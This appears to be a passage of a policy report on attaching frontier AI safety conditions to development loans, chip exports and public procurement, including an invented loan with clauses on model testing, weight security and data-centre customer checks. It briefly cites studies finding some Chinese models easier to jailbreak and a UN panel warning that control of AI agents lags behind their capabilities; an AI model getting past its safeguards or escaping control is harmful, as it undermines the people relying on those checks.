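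The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal that limits physical and remote access to the chips and requires checks on customers. (US officials now call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI.) The department will keep monitoring compliance. Qatar is rich enough not to need development loans, but a poorer country that wanted the same chips would probably have to accept similar terms.

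A rule from the same month directly affects borrower states. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk that somebody will pass the chips on. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if they file reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

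Another part of the rule requires data centre operators anywhere in the world that have advanced US chips to get a licence before selling large amounts of computing power to a company from Macau or from a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China.

If a start-up in Vietnam wants to rent thousands of chips in Johor, the operator must find out who owns it. If the parent company is in Shanghai, the operator needs a licence. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. The bureau may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for those countries to buy chips.

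This resembles the "know your customer" duty in anti-money-laundering law. The threat of a penalty can last longer than a loan, because a data centre needs new chips every few years and the United States can still punish an operator long after it has installed its first ones.

The rule does only part of what frontier safety would require. The bureau wants to stop companies from China and other embargoed countries from training models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. An operator has to ask who its customer is, but not whether the customer tests its models. Limits on access may also make it harder to steal model weights, although the Qatar announcement doesn't mention them.

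The November rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries.

### American packages and who pays for them

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to help US companies sell complete sets of AI technology abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department picked the first 33 groups of companies. Nineteen firms, including Microsoft and IBM, lead these groups, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

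*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) explains that each consortium has to offer hardware, data services, models, security and applications. US diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a "menu". The consortia get referrals to federal lenders and faster export reviews. A second phase lets companies apply for single deals without offering a whole package.

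Through the programme, the United States mainly asks foreign governments to buy American products. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, presented the offer at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He promised that buyers could keep sensitive data inside their borders and that the United States would not try to lock them in to one vendor (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The Commerce Department will also include some partner countries' own AI companies in the packages.

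These promises address a real worry about dependence on foreign technology. But a health ministry that stores its records with one cloud company and trains its staff on that company's tools will find it expensive to switch providers, even if the contract allows it.

Most of the potential money is at the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that the bank is allowed to have up to $135 billion in loans outstanding and had used about $34.1 billion of that. The unused $100 billion also has to cover exports such as aircraft and power equipment. By about June 2026, the bank had not said how much it would lend for AI, to whom or on what terms.

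The other commitments are smaller or vaguer. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announces a Treasury fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to AI adoption, but doesn't name a sum. The State Department has a $200 million programme for smartphones with AI in the Indo-Pacific, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

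MeriTalk also describes the Tech Corps, a new branch of the Peace Corps that plans to send up to 5,000 volunteers and advisers abroad over five years. They might help teachers plan lessons with AI or help a regional health office analyse its data. The Peace Corps expected them to start work in autumn 2026, after the first sales under the export programme. The Commerce Department picked the first packages only in mid-November, so that schedule has probably slipped and the programme is unlikely to have paid for much yet.

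In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the US government risked approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If they are right, the programme gives the United States little extra influence over buyers, including on safety.

### Why American aid leaves out severe risks

The Trump administration deliberately leaves safety rules out of these offers. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He discussed the Treasury's fund at the World Bank in the same speech, so its backers are unlikely to want frontier-safety conditions on its grants.

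The US government does take an interest in severe risks at home. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A ministry that buys an American package may therefore get a model that US officials have examined, but the requirements Stan lists don't include sharing the results with the buyer.

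CAISI is also leading work on voluntary standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The standards are meant to make agents secure and able to work together. They are the part of the US offer closest to frontier safety, and they could spread with the packages if American sellers adopt them.

Washington still accepts some forms of international cooperation. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the United States signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, which describes "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI as a basis for trust. The declaration is voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

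The State Department also runs Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips and minerals. Chile, Kazakhstan and Panama joined in June 2026. The department has offered agreements worth $1 million to $50 million for a system that verifies where shipments came from and speeds them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. Like the chip rules, this money is meant to secure hardware supplies and has nothing to do with testing models.

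Foreign buyers can also lose access because of American security concerns. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, argues that such sudden changes make China look like the more predictable partner (*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, CEIAS, 2026).

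### China's training, loans and open models

China has set up an international organisation for its AI assistance. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories. Kazakhstan signed three weeks after joining Pax Silica, which suggests that neither side requires its partners to avoid the other.

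Fudan University (2026) reports that more countries signed later that month, including Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify the agreement (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)). Brazil is also a founding member, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

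The agreement says AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. These functions could include a shared safety test, but the organisation has not announced one.

China's AI assistance is modest so far. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, or about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China will also set up AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system.

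Little is known about how the organisation will pay for its work. Blablová thinks the organisation mostly formalises what China already does with individual countries. She expects China's norms to spread more through the models and equipment countries install than through official documents.

A ministry that builds a chatbot on a Chinese open-weight model gets the developer's choices about which questions the model will answer, even if the two governments have signed nothing. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. A ministry using one of those models would get weaker safeguards along with the lower price. She adds that the new organisation could help by encouraging stricter testing.

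In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, warns that China could use training courses and technical standards to make state control of information look like normal practice. This is a forecast about an organisation that is barely running, and Caster accepts that China's leadership in AI governance is still more an ambition than a fact.

Since 2015 China has promoted cables, data centres and other digital projects abroad under the name Digital Silk Road. Cheap loans from its Export-Import Bank normally require that the main contractor be Chinese and that at least half of the equipment come from China.

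In 2021, Senegal opened a government data centre built with a Chinese loan and Huawei's help. Its president then ordered ministries to move their data there from servers abroad. The project tied Senegal to a Chinese supplier but also gave the government more control over where it keeps its data. Such a data centre mainly stores public records, so frontier model security was not an issue.

China's own AI governance documents do cover severe risks, including the danger of people losing control of the technology, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025). Tanner and colleagues describe how a Chinese government institute also invited organisations worldwide in July 2026 to pool their tools for testing models. A borrower state could gain useful skills by taking part, but its Chinese loans don't require it to.

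### EU money and EU law

The EU comes closest to offering money and AI rules together. Its Global Gateway programme, launched in December 2021, aimed to raise up to €300 billion for infrastructure abroad by 2027, much of it in loans and private investment. In the founding strategy, the EU promised to combine digital infrastructure with help on data protection, cybersecurity and "trustworthy AI". This help is mostly advice, which a government can ignore without having to repay the funding for infrastructure such as cables.

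EU candidates such as Moldova have to take the advice more seriously, because they must adopt the EU AI Act before they join. The officials the EU sends to help them can stay in a ministry for a year or more.

Much of what a candidate for EU membership learns to enforce under the AI Act will concern "high-risk" uses, because the European Commission itself enforces the rules for the most powerful models. A regulator in Moldova could enforce its entire part of the Act without learning how to tell whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

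In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties by 16 months, Tanner and colleagues report. A government outside the EU that had copied the original timetable could end up enforcing these rules before the EU does, with fewer staff and without the guidance that European regulators will eventually write.

### The UN's forum, scientists and unfunded fund

The United Nations offers every country a place in discussions of AI governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Secretary-General António Guterres had said the Dialogue should help prevent misuse and advance "common safety measures" (Daily Tribune (2026)). It cannot impose such measures, and its mandate so far covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

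Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. Poorer countries have an obvious reason for this order, since a ministry without computers or engineers can't do much about AI safety either. If a donor offers only safety training, few governments may accept it.

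The UN's scientific panel gives governments free information about severe AI risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa lead the 40-member panel. In its first report, the panel says that AI agents are quickly becoming more capable while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. It also estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent.

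The panel made no policy recommendations, because its leaders thought recommendations would make its evidence look political. An official in Malawi can therefore use the report to explain why dangerous abilities matter, but will have to find wording for a law or contract elsewhere.

Guterres also wants a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. UN News (2026) reports a target of $3 billion, which Guterres called less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue. Donors have not promised this amount.

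A report by Guterres suggests several ways to fund AI capacity building, some of which would give donors a say in what governments do. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes grants that depend on results, joint financing with development banks, and debt relief in return for commitments to build AI capacity. For instance, a creditor might cancel $20 million of a country's debt if the government spends that amount on AI training.

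A donor could define the result as a national team that can test AI models. The published options leave that choice open. Governments that ranked capacity first may prefer to spend the money on computers.

### Testing models together with Kenya

The most safety-specific help comes from national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that evaluate models. Ten members launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. Kenya was the only founding member that borrows from development banks.

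In a joint exercise in 2025, the members tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, to see whether safeguards against privacy breaches and against helping with crime still worked. The safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. A later exercise on AI agents covered data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity.

Kenya can contribute Swahili-speaking testers to this work. Few American testers speak the language, and an English-only test could miss a weakness that affects millions of people. Testing skills are also useful in Kenya, where organisations such as Jacaranda Health adapt foreign models to local languages.

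Before the network's first meeting, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) warned that working together takes staff time, capacity and possibly money. Britain can spare a few specialists for a joint exercise much more easily than Kenya can. Funding two or three full-time Kenyan testers would cost a donor less than almost any digital infrastructure project.

Trade agreements could bring more countries into such work. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says that a planned digital agreement in Southeast Asia will require its members to share facilities for testing AI and to adopt common safeguards for "high-impact" models. The ten countries it covers include Laos and Cambodia, which have few specialists of their own. ITU also counts 49 jurisdictions that endorse a code in which the G7 asks developers to evaluate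 frontier systems and report publicly. Endorsing the code requires very little of a government and gives it no right to see a company's unpublished tests.

Kenya faces the same limit inside the network. Its testers don't need a company's cooperation to test the Swahili answers of a model that anyone can download, but they do need it to check a closed model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. The companies have made agreements for such checks with the American and British institutes, and Kenya's testers will see the results only if the companies and the institutes decide to share them.

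## Could frontier-safety requirements be written into loans and purchases?

Unlike Kenya's testers, a government buying a closed model can require the developer's test results as a condition of the purchase. Neither the World Bank nor the EBRD requires its borrowers to do this yet. Whether the banks could write frontier-safety rules into their loans depends on the rule, because a state without a frontier lab can apply some rules to a supplier and some to a data centre, but has nobody to apply the others to.

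### What a borrower can ask for, and from whom

| Requirement | What a borrower state can do | Instrument that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Demand it of the supplier | Procurement condition |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Demand the developer's results from the supplier | Procurement condition |
| Outside audit of the developer | Demand a copy of an audit that another country's law requires | Procurement condition |
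| Incident reporting | Demand it of the supplier, and later legislate | Procurement condition, then a prior action |
| Tests of adapted open-weight models | Test them, or legislate to make the adapting organisation do so | Technical assistance, then a prior action |
| Security of model weights | Impose it on data centres in the country | Loan covenant, then an operating licence |
| Oversight of large computing sites | Impose it on data centres in the country | Loan covenant, then an operating licence |
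| Stopping a dangerous training run abroad | Nothing | None |

The first four rows depend on buying something. A frontier lab in California is out of reach of Kenyan law, so the Kenyan government can get the lab's safety documents most easily as a customer. Many of these documents already exist because the EU and some US states require them, and a developer can pass them on with little extra work.

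A host government has direct power over data centres in its country and could set security rules for every large one, whoever paid for it. A loan mainly gives the government a reason to start doing so and some money for inspectors.

A borrowing country needs a law to cover models its ministries don't buy, such as the chatbots its citizens use on their phones. But if a lender demands that law at the start, the country will probably pass one it can't enforce. Officials who first spend a few years reading test results for their own purchases will have a better idea of what to put in the law. Schwab and colleagues report that practitioners expect a similar progression, in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared tests and market expectations that work much like regulation.

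### An invented loan, clause by clause

This example is invented, and the costs are rough guesses. A development bank lends $150 million to a middle-income country. The government spends $30 million over five years on an assistant that answers citizens' questions about taxes, permits and benefits. A local software company builds it on an American frontier lab's model. Another $110 million goes towards a $400 million data centre with 10,000 advanced chips, which a private operator will run and rent out. The remaining $10 million pays for safety work.

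The frontier lab has no contract with the bank or the government, so the clauses have to go into the contracts with the software company and the data centre operator. The software company has to obtain matching promises from the lab.

> *Disclosure.* The bidder names the model it will use and its developer. The bidder also provides the developer's safety framework and latest outside audit, if there is one, and says which safety laws apply to the developer. After signing, the bidder gives the ministry 30 days' notice before changing the model.

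The ministry's purchasing team can check most of this in a few days, and the bank can look at it again before the ministry signs. Without the notice period, the ministry could choose a supplier because of one model's safety record and be using a different model by the time the assistant opened to the public.

> The supplier hands over the developer's test results on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, in as much detail as the developer gives its European customers. An independent tester tests the finished assistant in the national language before launch and after each change of model.

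The ministry cannot repeat the developer's tests for biological weapons, but it can check whether the developer ran them on this model and what the results were. The independent tester examines risks particular to the country, such as whether the developer's safeguards work less well in the national language or whether someone could trick the assistant into revealing another person's tax record.

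The clause calls for evidence because nobody can honestly promise that the model is safe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that no finite set of tests can give full assurance about a general-purpose system, since people can use it in unlimited ways. Navaie also checked ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers are a small sample, but the result is a good reason for the ministry to pay for its own tester.

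> *Incident notice.* The supplier tells the ministry about any serious safety incident involving the model, anywhere in the world, within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens lives.

These deadlines come from the California and New York laws, so an American lab should already have staff who can meet them. The national team that responds to cyberattacks would receive the reports and would need a plan for what to do next, such as switching the assistant off or cutting its access to tax records.

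Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests a way to get such plans from suppliers as well. A public authority would publish a set of possible emergencies, and AI labs, cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure would each file a plan for responding to them. The quality of a company's plan could then help determine whether the company may bid for public contracts. A ministry could try this on a small scale by giving bidders points for their plans.

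> *Weight security.* The operator will not store any frontier model's weights at the site until a specialist auditor confirms that the site meets level three on RAND's scale. The bank withholds $20 million until then. The auditor checks the site again every year.

The site can still open for other work before the audit, so the operator has some income while it improves its defences. Level three is a demanding target, and no AI company had reached it by September 2024. RAND wrote its scale for AI developers, so the auditor would have to adapt it to a company that rents out chips.

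> *Customer checks.* The operator identifies every customer and its real owner. If one wants more than 1,000 chips for longer than a month, the operator finds out what the customer plans to train and tells the national regulator before the work starts.

The limit follows from simple arithmetic. An advanced Nvidia chip from 2023 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. A thousand of them running for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) would perform about 10²⁴ operations. The whole site would need about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law. Newer chips are faster and training methods keep improving, so the regulator should be able to lower the limit.

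This clause goes further than the US export rules, because it covers customers from every country and requires reports on what they are training. The regulator could check the operator's reports with a method Belfield describes, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns nothing about the customer's work except that the chip is in use.

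> *Exit.* If the supplier breaks these terms or stops the service, the ministry can end the contract without penalty and take its records in a form another supplier can use. The supplier keeps ready a tested backup model from a different developer. The operator's duties on security and customers last as long as the site holds advanced chips, even after the loan closes.

A model can become unavailable through no fault of the supplier, as two of Anthropic's did in June 2026. The second model could be an open-weight one running in the country's own data centre, where no foreign company could switch it off. However, the World Bank's *World Development Report* says the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, so the ministry may have fewer good ones to choose from.

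Loan covenants usually end with the project, so the government would have to repeat the operator's duties in the site's lease or operating licence, where they can stay in force for decades.

| Clause | Who checks | Rough cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The ministry's purchasing team, then the bank | $0.15m |
| Test results | An independent testing company | $1.3m, for one test before launch and ten later ones |
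| Incident notice | The national cyberattack response team | $0.4m, for two extra staff |
| Weight security | A specialist auditor approved by the bank | $1.5m for audits and $5m for better defences |
| Customer checks | The national regulator | $1m |
| Exit | The ministry, which practises switching models once a year | $0.4m |

The clauses cost $9.75 million in total, or 6.5 percent of the loan. The data centre clauses cost $7.5 million, less than 2 percent of the site's construction cost. The assistant's clauses cost $2.25 million, or 7.5 percent of its budget. That is affordable for a $30 million system, but it is more than twice the entire budget of a $1 million farming chatbot. Small projects would have to rely on tests that someone else had paid for.

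### The borrower pays and the world gains

The clauses on the assistant mostly protect the country's own citizens, so the government has a reason to pay for them. It has much less reason to pay for weight security and customer checks, since most victims of an attack with a stolen model would probably be in other countries.

Suppose the $7.5 million of data centre measures are worth $20 million to the rest of the world and $2 million to the borrower, because they protect its records and attract some careful tenants. The world as a whole would gain a net $14.5 million. But a government that considered only its own country would see a loss of $5.5 million and refuse.

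The World Bank (2026) recognises this problem in its environmental lending. It says countries short of development finance "rationally focus on projects with the highest domestic returns", and the terms of ordinary loans don't reflect the benefits to other countries. Since February 2025 it has offered better terms for projects that help people abroad. *Catalyzing Local Solutions to Global Challenges* (World Bank, 2025) gives pollution, shared rivers and infectious disease as examples.

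A government with a suitable project can ask for a larger loan, a longer repayment period of up to 50 years, or a grant that makes the loan cheaper. Jakob Schwab (2026) reports in *Making Global Benefits Pay* that donors' contributions allow about $2 billion a year in extra lending. The grant fund is much smaller. It started with $200 million and had a target of $400 million by the end of 2025.

A larger or longer loan would do little for weight security. The government would need a grant, because it has to repay any loan and the benefits to other countries never reach its budget. In the example, any grant over $5.5 million would change its mind, even though the measures are worth $20 million to others. Jakob Schwab recommends paying only what it takes to get a project started, so that the money can fund more projects.

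To get a grant, a government has to show that the project brings large benefits to other countries and that it would not have gone ahead otherwise. Both would be difficult to show for AI security. Economists have estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions causes about $300 of harm. Nobody has a comparable figure for the theft of a model, so the $20 million in the example could be far too high or far too low. The data centre's tenants might also insist on good security and pay for it themselves, in which case a grant would be wasted.

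The Bank would also have to change how it thinks about digital projects. It counts digitalisation among the global challenges it wants to address, but Jakob Schwab points out that most of the benefit of digitalisation stays in the country that undertakes it. This is true of a tax assistant, but much of the benefit of a data centre's defences goes to other countries, as it does with disease control.

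The scheme does at least reach the right countries, since it is open mostly to middle-income borrowers, which are more likely than the poorest states to host large data centres. If the Bank accepted that securing model weights benefits other countries, a few million dollars per site would be a small part of its budget. It should pay only for defences that go beyond what tenants and US export rules already require.

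### Certifying countries instead of companies

A lender can influence only the projects it finances. Several researchers have proposed conditions that would cover a country's whole economy, by making its access to markets or chips depend on its AI rules.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries. It would set minimum standards for the most capable models, then check whether each country had put those standards into law and could enforce them. The proposal is based on how aviation, shipping and FATF work, where governments answer for the companies in their jurisdiction.

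A country that meets the standards would license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would have to account for their chips, protect the models they hold, and report customers who train frontier models. These duties are similar to those in the hypothetical loan, but they would apply to every large site in the country.

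Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell it chips. The organisation could make these restrictions a condition of certification. A country would then have to punish violators to keep its own market access, so enforcement would no longer depend on someone volunteering to start a dispute. Trager and colleagues accept that this arrangement could break down if a few of the largest markets left.

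A state without a frontier lab would have little to regulate at home. It could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself. Trager and colleagues think this would let developing countries take part at low cost.

That estimate leaves out what could be the largest cost. To take part, many borrowers would have to give up cheap models from uncertified countries. If a Vietnamese furniture company designed its chairs with a Chinese model, and China had not joined, other countries could refuse the chairs even if Vietnam had excellent AI laws. Customs officers would also have to find out which model the company had used, which could be even harder than tracing the polysilicon in a solar panel.

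### Chips and benefits in return for safety

Chips are easier to control than finished products. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Several stages of making these chips each depend on one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each of the nuclear-related goods that governments control for similar reasons has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

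A ban on chip sales would seriously threaten Malaysia's data centres but barely affect Malawi. Chip controls are therefore suited to enforcing requirements on data centres, but do almost nothing to enforce those that depend on purchases.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests adding a reward. The United States and its allies would offer other countries a package modelled loosely on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would regulate frontier AI, and the countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits. Countries that broke the rules could lose access to chips and models. The benefits could include cheaper access to models, help with adapting them, computing power, or cash, and recipients would help decide which.

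O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, sees the sharing as compensation for the burden of regulation. This addresses the problem in the hypothetical loan, where the borrower pays for security that mostly helps others. The form of compensation matters because a country that left the agreement could keep any chips and model weights it had received, whereas the other members could stop providing subsidised access or yearly grants.

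The proposal also has practical gaps, which O'Keefe acknowledges. Chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, nobody has settled how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost, and the scheme would need a large budget. *Chips for Peace* assumed that the United States would lead, but in 2026 the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI altogether.

The closest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government never enforced. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule divided countries into close allies with almost no restrictions, embargoed countries that could not buy chips, and a large group in between. A country's group depended more on its relations with Washington than on its safety laws, so a borrower in the middle group could not have moved up just by passing a good law on testing models.

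Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) argue in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that every country may be better off if all of them follow common safety standards, but each can gain by ignoring them, especially if it hopes to build its own AI industry. Making AI benefits conditional on taking part gives countries more reason to do so. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds that sharing benefits could appeal to the leading countries if it wins their companies new customers.

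Dennis and colleagues also warn that the bargain may not work, because market forces could spread AI without it. In January 2025, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and a government has little reason to accept new duties in exchange for something its citizens already have. The offer has to be something those citizens lack, such as reliable computing power or models that work well in their own languages.

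A leading country could also use such a bargain to apply pressure, by demanding support on unrelated issues or withdrawing the benefits after the recipient had built its public services around them. Some forms of sharing could even encourage a lagging country to join a risky race it would otherwise have avoided. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with safer help, such as basic digital infrastructure, while governments negotiate the rest. A development bank could provide that help now, and a loan contract at least states in advance what the borrower will get and must do.

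### No settled standard and too few testers

A contract needs to define what counts as an adequate test, and governments and companies have not agreed on a definition. O'Keefe called the content of frontier-safety standards "an open question" in 2024, partly because researchers do not know how to solve all the safety problems. The EU and several US states have since passed laws, but these leave developers much of the choice about which tests to run and what result would be too dangerous.

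The hypothetical loan avoids the problem by requiring whatever the developer gives its European customers. The ministry does not have to write its own standard, but the requirement becomes stricter or weaker as European rules change, and the borrower has no say in those changes. Developers also send some documents only to regulators in Brussels, so the ministry would not get those.

A lender could reduce this dependence by keeping a list of minimum tests in its standard bidding documents. The World Bank added its rule on forced labour in solar panels within about a year, but it would have to update a list of AI tests much more often.

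Finding people to carry out the tests may be harder. The World Bank's fund for the poorest states has 42 active digital projects. If each one bought an assistant and tested it separately at the invented prices above, together they would spend about $55 million over five years and compete for the same few specialists.

Most of these assistants would run on a handful of models, so a shared team could examine each model once, and each country would test only its local languages and services. A team of ten might cost $2 million a year. Adding $300,000 of local testing for each project would bring the total to about $23 million. Small states already share airline inspectors.

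*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes regional bodies for a related task, checking that AI chips comply with agreed rules. These bodies would be part of organisations such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and would also settle disputes and adapt the standards to local law. Relying on them would give borrowers more control than relying on American or British testers, but they would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts. A lender could help by paying for training several years before making the tests compulsory.

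### When a supplier threatens to leave

In July 2024 Nigeria's competition authority fined Meta $220 million after an investigation that began with WhatsApp's privacy policy. Among other things, the authority found that Meta gave Nigerians less control over their data than it gave Europeans. Nigeria's data protection commission demanded another $32.8 million in a separate case, and its advertising regulator demanded $37.5 million.

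In April 2025, a tribunal upheld the largest fine. Meta told a court that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid enforcement. The company objected in particular to the data protection commission's demand that it get approval before sending Nigerians' personal data abroad. The threat did not include WhatsApp, which millions of Nigerians use daily and which had prompted the investigation.

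Meta did not carry out its threat to leave Nigeria, and in October 2025 it settled with the country's data protection commission. So a threat to leave may be a bargaining position. But Nigeria has more than 200 million people, and few companies want to give up a market that large. Malawi has about a tenth as many people and could not be as confident that a company would stay.

A purchase puts the government in a somewhat stronger position than a fine does. The supplier learns the terms before it bids, can include the cost in its price, and gets paid for complying. If it dislikes the terms, it can decline to bid without cutting off a service that people already depend on. The government's main risk is that no good enough supplier will bid.

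That risk depends largely on how much extra work the clauses cause. Suppose a developer would have to spend $500,000 to prepare a set of safety documents. It might refuse for one ministry with a small contract, but if 50 ministries ask for the same set, the cost is $10,000 per ministry. Lenders therefore have good reason to agree on one set of clauses, and to start by requesting documents that developers already prepare for Europe and California. The World Bank's *World Development Report* argues more generally that cooperation gives developing countries more leverage when acting alone is not enough.

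Clauses that only some suppliers have to meet could make safety worse. If the disclosure terms deter an American lab from bidding, a local software company might win the contract with an open-weight model whose developer has published no safety tests. To prevent this, the ministry would have to require the company to run the missing tests itself or pay someone else to run them. The company's bid would then include a cost that the American lab had already paid, and its model might lose some of its price advantage.

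## Would borrower states or the lenders' shareholders resist?

A supplier that dislikes a safety clause can refuse to bid, but a borrower government has more choices. It can turn down the loan, bargain over the clause, stall, or sign and then do nothing. The countries that own the bank can also stop the clause before any borrower sees it. Their resistance looks like the bigger obstacle at the World Bank in 2026, because surveys suggest that officials in borrower states object to conditions less than lenders tend to think.

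### Rules that borrowers did not write

Most borrower states had no part in the main international agreements on AI. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations of the safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

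The count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, which nearly every government supported. The 118 countries had therefore not rejected international AI rules, and some of the seven initiatives, such as the G7's own statement, were not open to them. Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* argues that the figure is no cause for alarm, because it makes sense for the countries with the most advanced AI to act first. That is a good argument for letting the G7 regulate its own companies, but it is weaker when a bank makes Niger follow the G7's rules.

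Exclusion alone probably won't stop the rules from spreading, because most governments adopted the anti-money-laundering rules without helping to write them. But it gives opponents an argument in parliament. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Ethiopia, India and Indonesia, said that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. A lender might meet less resistance if it could cite a UN standard for testing models, but the UN hasn't written one. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the UN's scientific panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary and adopted by companies. A borrower could reasonably ask why the bank chose one over another.

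### Irrigation before AI safety

Some borrower governments have already signed warnings about severe AI risks. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". All except Brazil also supported a 2024 statement in Seoul on identifying when a model's risks become severe, for example because it could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Neither text obliges a government to do anything.

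When borrower governments set their own agenda, they give more attention to development, as governments did in their submissions before the UN's Geneva meeting. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is mainly about skills, data, infrastructure and uses such as farming and health. The Southeast Asian governments' 2024 guide is voluntary and covers the ordinary ethics of using AI in business.

A large 2025 survey of officials shows what AI safety has to compete with. *Reforming multilateral development banks* (Prizzon, Zeka and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank ODI Global, draws on responses from nearly 650 government and development-bank officials in 125 countries and about 250 interviews in 12 of them. When officials were asked which sectors each bank should work in, agriculture and water almost always ranked highest, and public administration was usually near the bottom. The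 survey did not ask about AI.

A finance minister who gives AI a low priority may still accept a safety clause if somebody else pays for it. When asked what matters most in judging whether a new project is financially worthwhile, 46 percent of the officials chose grants for particular parts of the project, the most common answer. This supports paying for a data centre's defences with a grant. If the money came out of an irrigation loan instead, the minister would have good reason to object.

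### The memory of structural adjustment

In the 1980s the World Bank began making "structural adjustment" loans to countries in economic crisis. The conditions included privatising state companies, cutting spending and devaluing currencies. Many people in Africa and Latin America still associate these loans with school fees, lost jobs and decisions that foreigners made for them.

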